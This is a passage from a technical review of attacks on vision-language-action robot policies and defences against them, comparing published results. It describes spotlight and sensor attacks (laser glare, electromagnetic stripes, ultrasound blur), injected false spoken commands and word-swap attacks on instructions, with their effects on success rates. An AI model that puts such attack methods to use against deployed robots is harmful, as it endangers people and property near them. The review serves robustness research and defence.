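Retraining only the encoder takes far less compute than retraining a whole policy, so attackers could now use a policy with the EDPA defence or SARF in place of the imitation. Defenders could run the same experiment to test their encoders' robustness. The outcome is hard to predict even for SARF, because UPA-RFAS diverts the attention of the instruction's words, while SARF's main loss term protects only the attention of the action tokens.

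## Defended models that ignore colour or a camera

A policy can also withstand an attack because it no longer uses the part of the input that the attack changes. It then does well in every test that doesn't need that information but fails at ordinary tasks that do. Watanabe and colleagues saw this happen with colour after they trained a policy on varied lighting to protect it from a spotlight.

### The spotlight attack

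FLARE, Watanabe and colleagues' attack, shines a lamp on the robot's workspace. The attacker has no access to the policy's parameters or gradients and controls only six numbers: the colour's hue, saturation and brightness, the light's intensity, the lamp's height and the beam's width. The light stays the same in every attempt.

Without gradients, FLARE has to search by trial and error. It tries a setting, runs the robot in simulation and uses the results so far to choose the next setting, for 300 trials. The aim is to find the setting $\theta$ with the highest average value of

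$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\lVert P_t - P'_t\rVert + 2\,\lVert P_T - P'_T\rVert + 5F$$

Here $P_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$ in normal light and $P'_t$ is its position under the spotlight. $S$ is the maximum number of steps, $T$ is the final step, and $F$ is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise. FLARE scores whole attempts, so it includes errors that build up over a task.

The group tested SmolVLA on three LIBERO suites. They then trained a second copy on images with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Hue could shift by up to 180 degrees in either direction, which covers the whole colour wheel, and brightness could fall to a fifth of its original level or rise to three times it.

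| Suite and training | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight | Greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, ordinary | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial, augmented | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Object, ordinary | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Object, augmented | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| Long, ordinary | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long, augmented | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

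The ordinary policy failed every attempt under the optimised light, and its gripper strayed up to 115.5 cm from its path. Most attempts also failed under randomly chosen lights, so the weakness matters even without an attacker. OpenVLA did little better under an optimised light, succeeding in 1.6% of attempts on Spatial and about 11% and 10% on the other two suites.

The augmented policy looks almost immune, since an optimised light harmed it no more than a random one. Lighting may hardly affect this policy, or Watanabe and colleagues may have optimised the light only against the ordinary policy. They don't say whether they repeated the search against the augmented one, and they leave attacks that adapt during a task to future work.

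### What the greyscale test shows

The augmented policy succeeded in 90.5% of attempts on Object without colour, compared with 89.8% with colour. The researchers concluded that the policy had learned to treat colour as noise and to rely on shape and position.

The greyscale result alone doesn't prove this. The random changes in training could turn an image grey by reducing its saturation to zero, so the augmented policy had practised on nearly colourless images. The ordinary policy may have collapsed only because grey images were unfamiliar to it. The test shows only that the augmented policy doesn't need colour for LIBERO. Testing whether it can still use colour would take a task that requires it, and LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart objects of the same shape by colour alone.

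### Choosing between a red and a blue ball

The group built such a task with a real SO-101 arm and two cameras. A red ball and a blue ball of the same shape lay in front of the robot, and the instruction named one of them. The 240 training demonstrations covered every arrangement of the balls over four positions. A simpler task had only a red ball, which the robot had to put into a black bin.

The table includes the group's own defence (ChromaGuard) and the larger policy π0.5. Each one-ball result comes from 40 trials and each two-ball result from 80. The last column shows how often the robot took the correct ball among the trials that ended in success or with the wrong ball. It is calculated from the success rates and the reported causes of failure.

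| Policy and training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, spotlight | Correct ball, normal light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, ordinary | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% | 63 of 65 |
| SmolVLA, augmented | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% | 39 of 76 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 76 of 76 |
| π0.5, ordinary | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% | 38 of 73 |
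| π0.5, augmented | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% | 32 of 70 |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% | 41 of 80 |

With one ball, augmentation helped SmolVLA greatly under the spotlight and did no harm in normal light. With two balls and no attack, augmentation lowered success from 78.8% to 48.8%. The augmented policy could still grasp and carry a ball, but it chose the correct one 39 times out of 76, which is about chance.

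This happens because a hue shift changes the balls' colours but not the recorded movement. On the colour wheel, red is at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240, so a shift of 120 degrees turns the blue ball red and the red ball green, while the recorded movement still goes to the ball that used to be red. Over all possible shifts, each ball is equally likely to have any hue, so a ball's hue does not help predict whether the instruction refers to it. A policy could in principle work out the shift from an object of known colour, such as the robot arm, and undo it, but SmolVLA evidently did not learn to do that.

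### Keeping the hue fixed

ChromaGuard uses the same random changes but never shifts the hue. With it, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of two-ball trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. It also did better than the ordinary policy when neither was attacked. Only two of the ordinary policy's 17 failures involved the wrong ball, so most of that gain must come from better grasping and carrying.

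ChromaGuard draws its four settings (saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness) at random because the group judged that an inner search would take too much computation. Random draws replace a search much better for four settings than they would for pixel noise. About one draw in 600 puts all four settings in the most harmful fifth of their ranges, so this happens about 160 times over 100,000 training steps, even with a single draw per step. With thousands of independent pixel values, it would practically never happen. Random draws still give the hardest lighting little weight in training. One compromise is to draw several combinations of settings for each image and train on the one with the highest loss, which takes extra forward passes but no extra gradient computations.

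In further trials, when the group also kept brightness fixed, success in the two-ball task fell to 67.5% in normal light and 60.0% under the spotlight. Narrower ranges for brightness and saturation gave 82.5% and 45.0%. Keeping saturation fixed made almost no difference, at 92.5% and 87.5%. None of these versions took the wrong ball in normal light. Preserving hue was therefore enough to preserve the choice of ball, and much of the protection against the spotlight came from varying brightness widely.

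A harder task used red and pink objects, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. ChromaGuard varies both, yet it reached 82.5% in normal light, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training and 50.0% for full augmentation, in 40 trials each. One likely reason is that a change in saturation affects the whole image, so red usually remains the stronger colour and "take the stronger colour" still works. The hue shifts that erased the other distinction leave no such simple rule. Under the spotlight, ChromaGuard fell to 72.5%, and all 11 failures involved the wrong object.

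The results for π0.5 are much less informative. ChromaGuard protected it well in the one-ball task, but in the two-ball task π0.5 chose at random after every kind of training, including ordinary training. The experiment therefore can't show whether ChromaGuard preserves the ability to choose the correct ball. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's pre-training is the cause. π0.5 may instead have distinguished the colours but ignored the word "red" or "blue" in the instruction, which would also make its choices random.

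### When the correct action stays the same

The two-ball task violates a condition that adversarial training and augmentation both rely on. Let $o$ be the camera images, $\ell$ the instruction, $T$ an alteration and $a^*$ the correct action. Training on the altered images with the recorded action makes sense only if

$$a^*(T(o),\,\ell) = a^*(o,\,\ell)$$

After an alteration, the recorded action must still be correct, even if other actions are too. The small alterations allowed for image classifiers usually meet this condition, but those that matter for robots are often far larger, so the condition must be checked for each kind of alteration.

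Several other methods, like the input training of Guo and colleagues, build the condition into their design. *InfiNoVA* (2026) generates images of a demonstration from new camera positions and reuses the recorded action, because moving the camera does not move the bowl or the robot. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) requires agreement between views only for the part of the output that should not depend on the viewpoint, and trains the rest separately for each view.

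Where the condition holds, training a policy to give the same action can help considerably. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared two policies trained on demonstrations filmed by several cameras at once. One was trained with an added term that made its actions agree across views. On a real robot with cameras in new positions, the policy with this term succeeded in 67 of 90 trials, and the one without it succeeded in 48. With familiar camera positions they performed about equally, with 79 and 80 successes.

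The condition also depends on the task. A hue shift that is harmless when there is one ball on the table is destructive when there are two. Developers of a general-purpose policy would have to check an alteration against everything the robot may later have to do, and the training tasks cover only some of that. Augmented SmolVLA met the condition on nearly all of LIBERO, so the only sign of a problem there was an eight-point drop in success in normal light on the Long suite.

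A benchmark can also fail to reveal that a policy ignores its instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that rewording the instruction lowered success less than almost any other disturbance it tested. The paper argues that many policies use the instruction less than one would expect and guess the task from the scene. Rewording has no effect on a policy that ignores the instruction, so a test of language understanding has to use a new instruction that requires the robot to do something else in the same scene.

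### Policies that depend on one camera

A defended model can also ignore a whole camera. Many VLA policies combine a scene camera, which views the workspace from outside, with a wrist camera close to the gripper. In their work on transferring defences, Zhang and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen, *Does Adversarial Training Improve Generalization in Multi-View VLAs?*, for a failure called view collapse that appears in such policies under adversarial training. The name suggests that the policy stops making proper use of all its cameras. The paper also proposes a mitigation.

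A simple model shows how adversarial training could cause this. Suppose a policy estimates an object's position by averaging the estimates from its two cameras, with weight $w$ on the scene camera and $1-w$ on the wrist camera. Each estimate has an independent random error of typically 1 cm, and an attacker can shift the wrist camera's estimate by 3 cm. The expected squared error under attack is

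$$w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 9(1-w)^2$$

Without the attacker, the best weight on the scene camera is one half. With the attacker, it is 10/11, so training against this attack leaves the wrist camera with only 9% of the weight. This reduces the typical error under attack from 1.7 cm to 0.95 cm but raises it from 0.71 cm to 0.91 cm when there is no attack. The policy also makes little use of the wrist camera when someone walks in front of the scene camera, and the training loss doesn't penalize this unless the training images include such cases.

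Policies rely heavily on one camera even without adversarial training. *FocusVLA* (2026) hid one view at a time from π0.5 during the stages of a task that call for an overview of the scene. Success fell from 85.0% to 65.0% without the global view but to 20.0% without the local one, although the global view should have mattered more at those stages. In failed attempts, the policy's attention was more concentrated on the local view and changed less over time. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that the policy LaWAM relied more on the scene camera, while others were more sensitive to the wrist camera. Success dropped sharply whether one camera supplied outdated images or none, so the policies did not simply switch to the remaining view. They handled contradictory views worst when the views showed an object in different places.

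This dependence can make robustness scores misleading. *LIBERO-Plus* found that policies with a wrist camera cope better when the scene camera moves. But *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* points out that such a policy may score well either because it understands the scene from the new angle or because it relies on the wrist camera, which hasn't moved relative to the gripper. Its experiments therefore use policies with only a scene camera.

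The obvious countermeasure is to hide part of the input during training. *MaskVLA* (2026) randomly masks a small portion of the main camera's image, such as 10%, so the policy must learn more from the wrist camera. One recipe in *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) blacks out one of the two cameras in 20% of training samples, choosing each equally often. Both methods are forms of augmentation, so the condition on the correct action applies to them too. If only the wrist camera shows whether the gripper is aligned with a handle, blacking it out removes the information that the recorded movement depended on. The policy can then reproduce the movement only by guessing from what usually happens in the demonstrations.

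### Side effects of training the visual encoder

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a policy keeps its other abilities. In *VLA-Retain*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained five VLA policies on images from altered camera positions or on noisy images. Neither alteration changes the correct movement. They used ordinary fine-tuning without an attacker, but changed only the visual encoder and the layer connecting it to the rest of the model, much as the patch defences do. They tested each policy before and after fine-tuning, using the same 10,030 simulated attempts from LIBERO-Plus, which cover seven kinds of disturbance.

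The table shows the results of training on altered camera positions. All changes are in percentage points.

| Policy | Success with altered camera | Average change, other six disturbances | Largest drop | Change on original LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2% → 94.5% | +1.4 | −2.8 (object layout) | −0.6 |
| π0.5 | 70.7% → 92.7% | −0.3 | −3.9 (image noise) | −0.7 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8% → 83.4% | −5.2 | −12.4 (robot's starting state) | −0.3 |
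| NORA-1.5 | 6.0% → 34.7% | −10.1 | −17.8 | −13.4 |
| X-VLA | 19.6% → 89.0% | −4.6 | −10.7 (image noise) | −3.8 |

X-VLA gained 69.4 points on altered camera positions but got worse under five of the other six disturbances. OpenVLA-OFT gained 39.3 points on altered camera positions and improved slightly on average under the other six, though it lost a little when objects were rearranged. This contrast held in all three training runs of each policy.

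Some of the losses were unrelated to image quality. Success with reworded instructions fell in nine of the ten combinations of policy and training method. X-VLA's fell from 73.0% to 66.4%, although its language-processing layers were unchanged. The language layers had learned to work with the original encoder's vectors, and the new vectors fit them less well.

It is unclear why OpenVLA-OFT fared better. The visual parts make up 11% of its parameters, compared with 41% of X-VLA's, and across the five policies, those with a larger visual share tended to have larger losses (rank correlation −0.70). But with only five policies, a correlation that strong would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

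An overall average would have hidden most of this. X-VLA's success over all seven disturbances rose by 7.0 points because the gain on camera positions outweighed everything else. Success on the original tasks was also an unreliable sign of damage. InternVLA-A1.5 lost only 0.3 points there but 12.4 when the robot started from an unusual state. Papers on patch defences usually measure a defence's harm by success without a patch, and *VLA-Retain* suggests that this can miss considerable damage. Training on a mixture of disturbances raised every policy's overall result compared with training on one kind, but each policy still got worse under at least one disturbance.

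The group also tried to limit the side effects, most simply by moving the visual parameters only three quarters of the way from their original values to their new ones. X-VLA then kept 59.8 points of its gain, and its average loss elsewhere disappeared. OpenVLA-OFT kept 36.9 points and improved by 2.3 elsewhere. This method needs no further training, so it would be easy to try on an encoder trained against patches, although it might also remove some of the protection.

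A second remedy penalised changes in the encoder's vectors, especially in the numbers that most affected the action loss. It turned X-VLA's average drop into a gain of 1.2 points but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's results on everything except camera positions by 23.1 points. The EDPA defence also ties a new encoder to a frozen copy of the old one, but it did not damage OpenVLA-OFT in this way. One difference is that its frozen copy processes the clean image, so the new encoder learns to undo the disturbance. In *VLA-Retain*, both encoders process the same altered image, so the penalty partly preserves the errors that training should remove. This difference may explain why OpenVLA-OFT gained only 13.6 points on camera positions, but it does not explain the large drop in its other results.

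### Training a policy to react as well as to ignore

All the defences so far reward a policy for staying the same when its input changes. A policy that made the same movement whatever it saw would satisfy that demand perfectly. Only the ordinary training loss prevents this, and it does so only for abilities that the training tasks need. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, add the opposite demand. Their method, PAIR-VLA, trains a policy with PPO in simulation and makes two altered versions of each image. In one, the background is different and irrelevant objects are gone, so the correct action is the same. In the other, the object the robot has to handle has moved or turned, so the correct action may differ. The loss for one image is

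$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\, D\big(\pi(o)\,\Vert\,\pi(o_{\text{same}})\big) - \beta\,\min\big\{c,\; D\big(\pi(o)\,\Vert\,\pi(o_{\text{diff}})\big)\big\}$$

Here $\pi(o)$ gives the policy's action probabilities for the original image, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term resembles the one in TRADES but uses a ready-made alteration instead of the worst-case one. The third term rewards the policy for acting differently when the target has moved. The limit $c$ caps this reward so that the policy can't keep increasing it by exaggerating the difference.

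Suppose the policy reaches left with 90% probability and right with 10%, and the target then moves to the other side. If the probabilities stay the same, $D$ is 0 and the third term does not lower the loss. If they change to 20% and 80%, $D$ is about 1.15 and the loss falls.

Peng and colleagues tested PAIR-VLA in the simulator ManiSkill3 with new irrelevant objects, textures, target positions, viewpoints and lighting. Compared with PPO alone, it raised average success by 16.6 points for π0.5 and 9.1 points for OpenVLA. The policies also improved under changed lighting, although neither altered image included it. Adding the third term, which teaches the policy to react to relevant changes, also made it more robust to irrelevant ones. The altered images did not cause the collapse that Grooten and Vanschoren saw when they gave such images to the actor. One likely reason is that the PPO term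 still uses the image from which the robot chose its movement, and the altered images enter only through the two added terms.

The method draws backgrounds and object positions at random instead of using an inner search, and these tests did not include an optimised attack. The third term rewards any difference in behaviour, including a wrong one, so the task reward has to ensure that the movement is correct. The designer also has to decide beforehand which changes matter. Peng and colleagues moved the target object but did not recolour it. To protect the choice between a red and a blue ball, a designer would have to recognise that the robot might need colour and add a second image with the two colours swapped.

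## Attacks through sensors and instructions

Unlike an image classifier that takes a single picture, a robot may have two cameras and a microphone, with software that transcribes spoken instructions. An attacker can interfere with any of these inputs or with several at once, so adversarial training needs a perturbation budget for each, and the budgets have no common unit.

### Why one budget cannot cover every input

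A budget for instructions has to count changed words, but a one-word change can affect the task very little or a great deal. Replacing "in" with "into" leaves the task unchanged, while replacing "large" with "small" may send the robot to another object, making the recorded movement wrong for the new instruction.

Sensor faults follow the physics of the device. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Menace*, simulated electromagnetic interference that makes a camera decode colours wrongly in horizontal stripes. The extended version of *Phantom Menace* (2025) gives the rule for a pixel inside a stripe:

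$$R' = 2.5\,G, \qquad G' = \frac{R+B}{2} - 50, \qquad B' = 2.5\,G$$

The simulated attack turns a grey pixel, with red, green and blue values of 100, into a purple one with values of 250, 50 and 250. Red and blue each rise by 150 levels, almost 19 times the usual budget of 8. A pixel budget large enough to allow this would allow nearly any picture, yet the attack has only one setting, the number of stripes. The spotlight attack of Watanabe and colleagues has six. A range for each physical setting therefore describes such attacks much better than a limit on pixel changes.

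The size of a pixel change also poorly predicts the harm it does. In the same simulations, weak laser glare could change a pixel by up to 25 levels, but it lowered OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO only from 76.5% to 73.8%. A weak transmission fault, which removed a tenth of the image rows and moved the rows below them up, lowered average success to 17.9%.

### How the combinations multiply

Let $I$ be the camera images, $T$ the instruction and $a$ the recorded action. With separate budgets $\mathcal{S}_I$ and $\mathcal{S}_T$, the joint problem is

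$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_I\in\mathcal{S}_I,\;\delta_T\in\mathcal{S}_T} L(\theta,\; I\oplus\delta_I,\; T\oplus\delta_T,\; a)\right]$$

where $\oplus$ means applying the alteration, whether that adds noise, blurs the image or swaps a word. The formula makes sense only if $a$ remains correct for every alteration in both sets.

The inner maximisation now has to search combinations of instruction changes and camera faults. "Put the bowl on the plate" has six words. If each word has ten possible replacements and the attacker may swap one, there are 61 versions of the instruction, including the original. If the robot has two cameras, and each can be undisturbed or have one of six faults at one of three strengths, there are 19 states per camera. Changing one input at a time takes 97 evaluations of the policy, but checking every combination takes 61 × 19 × 19, or 22,021. If the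 attacker may swap up to two words, the total rises to 563,521. A PGD search over the pixels would have to run for each combination.

Searching for each alteration separately may miss harmful combinations, because the effects may not simply add up. A policy might succeed without an instruction because the scene shows what to do, and with a blurred image because the instruction names the object. With both alterations, it would lack both cues and could fail, even though neither alteration looks dangerous when tested alone.

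### Eight attacks on real sensors

Lu and colleagues selected eight attacks from security research, six on cameras and two on microphones. They recorded or reproduced the effect of each attack, simulated it in LIBERO at three strengths, and then attacked a real robot.

Lu and colleagues' defence first trains a policy on clean data, then continues with a mixture in which 30% of the data contains a camera attack. They call this adversarial training, but the algorithm draws the type and strength of each attack at random, with no inner maximisation, so the defence is data augmentation. A real search would be feasible, because six attacks at three strengths give only 18 settings. Trying all of them on each batch would take 18 forward passes, and training would need about seven times as much compute.

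The table gives success rates before and after the defence for attacks of medium strength. Each figure is an average over the four LIBERO suites, calculated from the paper's results.

| Attack | Effect on the image | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 76.5% → 73.7% | 97.1% → 96.4% | 94.2% → 91.8% |
| Laser blinding | Glare | 52.5% → 70.4% | 94.9% → 97.0% | 91.7% → 91.8% |
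| Light projection | A projected pattern | 42.5% → 45.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% | 90.7% → 91.8% |
| Laser colour strip | A coloured band | 24.4% → 68.2% | 90.3% → 95.8% | 90.2% → 91.6% |
| Electromagnetic colour strip | Purple stripes | 42.6% → 61.6% | 95.7% → 96.3% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | Missing rows | 4.2% → 15.6% | 74.6% → 93.2% | 83.8% → 91.2% |
| Ultrasound blur | False motion correction | 0.1% → 44.4% | 68.4% → 96.5% | 88.8% → 93.0% |

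Random sampling raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success under the six attacks from 86.6% to 95.8% and reduced its clean success by less than one percentage point. OpenVLA improved from 27.7% to 50.9% but remained weak against truncation and projected patterns. π0 had little room to improve at this attack strength.

Training and testing used the same six attacks, so these results don't show how the defence handles an unfamiliar one. Lu and colleagues also report results with the defence only for medium-strength attacks. Without the defence, strong glare reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0's to about 53%, so the strong attacks would have been a more informative test for π0.

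### Camera and microphone attacks on a real arm

The real robot was a Franka arm with two cameras and a microphone. The group fine-tuned four policies on an hour of block-moving demonstrations and ran ten trials of each policy under each attack. Without an attack, OpenVLA succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, OpenVLA-OFT in 8, and π0 and π0-FAST in all 10.

Under the camera attacks, the four policies together succeeded in 12 of 240 trials, and 11 of those successes were π0's. These results agree only partly with the simulation, although Lu and colleagues see strong agreement. In simulation, π0 still averaged 91% success under strong light projection, but on the arm it succeeded only one time in ten. The physical attacks may have been harsher than their simulated versions, or an hour of demonstrations may have produced less robust policies. Nobody tested the defended policies on the arm, so their high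 simulated scores after training are weak evidence of protection against a real laser.

The simulated and real-arm results agree much better for the microphone attacks. One attack drowns out the spoken instruction with inaudible sound, simulated as an empty instruction. The other adds a false command not to move. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 62.5% of attempts without an instruction but in only 1.8% with the false command, while π0 succeeded in 18.5% without an instruction and 78.3% with the false command. On the arm, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 7 trials without the instruction and in none with the false command, while π0 succeeded in none without the instruction and in 9 with the false command.

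OpenVLA-OFT could often succeed without an instruction because many LIBERO scenes have only one task. In the Goal suite, where every task uses the same scene, it succeeded 10.2% of the time without an instruction. Lu and colleagues say it is vulnerable to false commands because one of its modules lets the instruction influence how the policy processes the image. They also suggest that OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are more vulnerable because they are built on language models, but π0 contains one too. π0 clearly needs its instruction, so it must have some other way of completing the task when an extra command follows. The defence trains only on camera attacks and was not tested against false commands.

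### Robustness training before task training

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, trained policies on disturbances to both images and instructions. They argue that mixing clean and disturbed data in one training run creates a conflict. On clean data, the policy should respond to small details. On disturbed data, it should ignore many of them. Their method therefore trains in two stages:

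$$\theta_1 = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,\delta}\left[\ell(\theta,\, \delta(\tau))\right], \qquad \theta_2 = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\ell(\theta,\, \tau)\right] \text{ starting from } \theta_1$$

Here $\tau$ is a demonstration, $\delta$ is a disturbance and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on the recorded actions. The robustness stage takes 50,000 steps, first with altered instructions and then with altered images, and the disturbances become more frequent and more severe. The final stage takes 8,000 steps on clean data at a tenth of the learning rate. As in *Phantom Menace*, the algorithm draws the disturbances at random, so this method is also augmentation.

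Xie and colleagues control the severity of most disturbances by giving each a difficulty between 0 and 1. For added text, difficulty is the amount of noise relative to the length of the instruction. For a covered image, it is the share of pixels hidden, and for a rotated image, it is the angle relative to the largest angle allowed. Text and image disturbances share this scale, but two disturbances with the same difficulty can do different amounts of harm. At intermediate settings, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 65.5% of attempts with random image noise and 5.3% with cropped images.

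The group tested 28 disturbances, 12 to the instruction and 16 to the images, and left nine of them out of training. The table shows averages, calculated from the paper's results, for success before and after STRONG-VLA.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% → 69.3% | 96.5% → 95.8% | 89.8% → 92.5% |
| Instruction, used in training | 47.1% → 68.1% | 52.9% → 89.4% | 55.1% → 89.0% |
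| Instruction, new | 44.9% → 55.8% | 55.8% → 82.2% | 51.4% → 61.5% |
| Images, used in training | 47.0% → 51.3% | 92.8% → 95.0% | 84.7% → 91.0% |
| Images, new | 68.6% → 68.6% | 95.6% → 95.0% | 91.4% → 92.0% |
| Instruction and images together | 23.9% → 47.2% | 59.2% → 82.1% | 45.3% → 88.2% |

The gains against attacks on instructions are large, especially for false commands. Before training, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 1.5% of attempts when the text contained a false command, close to the 1.8% in *Phantom Menace*. After training, it averaged 80.8%. Some of this protection extends to kinds of text left out of training. When a description of the room preceded the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rose from 1.8% to 70.0%, but π0 reached only 18.0% in the same test.

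Xie and colleagues conclude that robustness to image disturbances generalises poorly. The new image disturbances are a weak test of this, because they are familiar kinds of noise that change from frame to frame, and they hardly harmed the original policies. Better evidence is that robustness to random noise did not carry over even to stronger random noise. After training on random noise, OpenVLA succeeded in 65.0% of attempts at the usual test strength but in only 1.0% at the stronger level used to test RobustVLA, hardly better than the original policy.

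The combined tests also suggest that disturbances can interact. Adding meaningless characters after the instruction lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate to 25.8%, and covering part of the image lowered it to 35.8%. If the two effects were independent, about 13% of attempts would succeed with both, but only 6.0% did. For π0, the same calculation gives 38%, close to the measured 39.8%. Searching over combinations therefore seems more important for OpenVLA than for π0, at least for this pair.

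### Was joint training really the problem?

The ablations on OpenVLA give only modest support for separating the stages:

| Training | Instruction, used in training | Instruction, new | Images, used in training | Images, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 44.9% | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| Clean and disturbed data mixed | 65.6% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| Robustness stage only | 60.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
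| Both stages, no increase in difficulty | 62.6% | 51.9% | 46.1% | 64.4% |
| Full STRONG-VLA | 68.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.6% |

Mixed training achieved 88% of the full method's gain on familiar instruction disturbances and nearly all of its gain on familiar image disturbances. The full method's lead over mixed training was at most about three points. Mixed training did better than the two-stage version that did not gradually increase difficulty, so separating the stages was not enough on its own.

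Xie and colleagues also measured whether the clean and disturbed losses pull the parameters in different directions. If $g_c$ and $g_d$ are the gradients of the two losses, a small training step of size $\eta$ on disturbed data changes the clean loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_c\cdot g_d = -\eta\,\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_d\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. The step harms clean performance only if the cosine is negative. In the original OpenVLA, the cosine was 0.09 for disturbed instructions, 0.51 for disturbed images and 0.08 for both together. Training on disturbed instructions would thus have helped very little with clean ones, but on average the gradients did not conflict. After mixed training, the cosines were higher still, at 0.50, 0.66 and 0.45. Conflicts on individual examples could still exist, because an average can hide them.

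The full method reached lower losses than mixed training, both on clean data (0.013 versus 0.155) and when both inputs were disturbed (0.085 versus 0.206). The order of the stages may explain the difference, but so may the final 8,000 steps at a low learning rate. Ending mixed training with an equally low rate would help separate the two explanations.

Tests of OpenVLA-OFT on a real AIRBOT arm gave inconsistent results across two tasks, with ten trials per condition. On the task of putting a carrot in a bowl, all 20 trials with disturbed instructions failed before STRONG-VLA training and all 20 succeeded after it. On the task of putting a cube on a plate, successes with disturbed instructions rose only from 2 to 4 out of 20, and successes without disturbance fell from 8 to 6 out of 10. With disturbed images, successes rose from 11 to 17 out of 30 on the cube task and from 18 to 25 out of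 30 on the carrot task.

### When changed words change the task

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, attacked OpenVLA's images and instructions, separately and together. Some attacks in their suite, VLA-Fool, use gradients to find the most influential word in an instruction and then try replacements. With an unrestricted search, OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO was 21%. The rate was 26% with attacks that replaced an object's name with a vaguer term, 44% with those that changed attributes such as colour or size, and about 50% with those that added a negation or changed a comparison.

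Some of these failures may be correct responses to the altered instruction. If the attack changes "red" to "blue" and the robot picks up the blue object, the test counts a failure because the original task was to take the red one. Adversarial training on such examples would pair the word "blue" with a movement towards the red object, so the policy would learn to ignore colour words, much as SmolVLA learned to ignore colours.

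False commands are harder to handle because the correct response depends on who is speaking. STRONG-VLA trains a policy to finish the original task even when the text also tells it to do something else. That is right if an attacker added the command, but a user who asks for a cup and then says "stop" wants the robot to stop. The text may be identical in both cases, so limiting the number of changed words cannot distinguish them. A test of such a defence should also measure how often the robot obeys when the user changes the instruction.

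VLA-Fool's combined attack looks for changes to the image and the text that disrupt the match between them. With $p_i$ for the vector of image region $i$ and $w_j$ for the vector of word $j$, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p_i', w_j')\right|$$

where the primes mark the vectors after the attack, and $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of regions and words. The attack needs no information about the correct movement. It left an average success rate of about 2.5%.

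This figure shows that the attack works, but not that combining the inputs made it stronger, because a patch on the robot's arm was enough by itself to reduce success to zero. The results also cover only pairs of different LIBERO suites. That suggests the attack combined material from two suites, in which case some instructions may have referred to something that was not in the scene. Each task had only five trials, and Yan and colleagues do not report the success rate without an attack.

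### Images with many captions

Researchers have trained vision-language models with an inner search over both images and text. Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, trained CLIP and two similar models to match photographs with captions while an attacker altered both. They describe this as the first defence of its kind, although Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, had already trained CLIP against image, text and combined attacks.

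Waseda and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to two brightness levels and replace one token in the caption. To avoid searching all combinations, they change the caption first and then run two PGD steps on the image against the altered caption. Reversing the order made little difference. Searching the caption again afterward improved robustness slightly but took 59% more time.

The choice of loss affected computing time far more. CLIP's training loss compares every image in a batch with every caption, and a word search on that loss took 461 seconds per training step. Searching instead for the word that most reduces the similarity between one image and its caption took 8.8 seconds. Over 5,000 steps, the first search would take nearly 27 days and the second about 12 hours.

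Training with random word edits worked almost as well as training with the word search, and each step took less than half the time. Under a strong combined attack, CLIP matched 35.5% of images to a correct caption after training with random edits and 37.5% after training with the search. When only one word can change, random edits cover much of what a search could find. The random draws in STRONG-VLA may therefore be a smaller weakness for short text changes than they would be for pixel noise.

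The "one-to-many relationships" in the paper's title are also a difficulty for robot policies. One correct caption for a photograph may mention a man's glasses, and another may mention his orange hat. Training on a single caption per image treats one partial description as the only right answer. When Waseda and colleagues added four more human captions for each image, the score under the combined attack rose from 37.5% to 45.6%, and the score without an attack rose from 83.7% to 85.7%.

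Much of this gain may come from having more data. In a controlled test with 30,000 original pairs, the score under attack was 10.8%. Adding 60,000 generated images and 60,000 extra captions as separate pairs raised it to 15.5%. Linking each original to several of the additions raised it only slightly further, to 16.3%.

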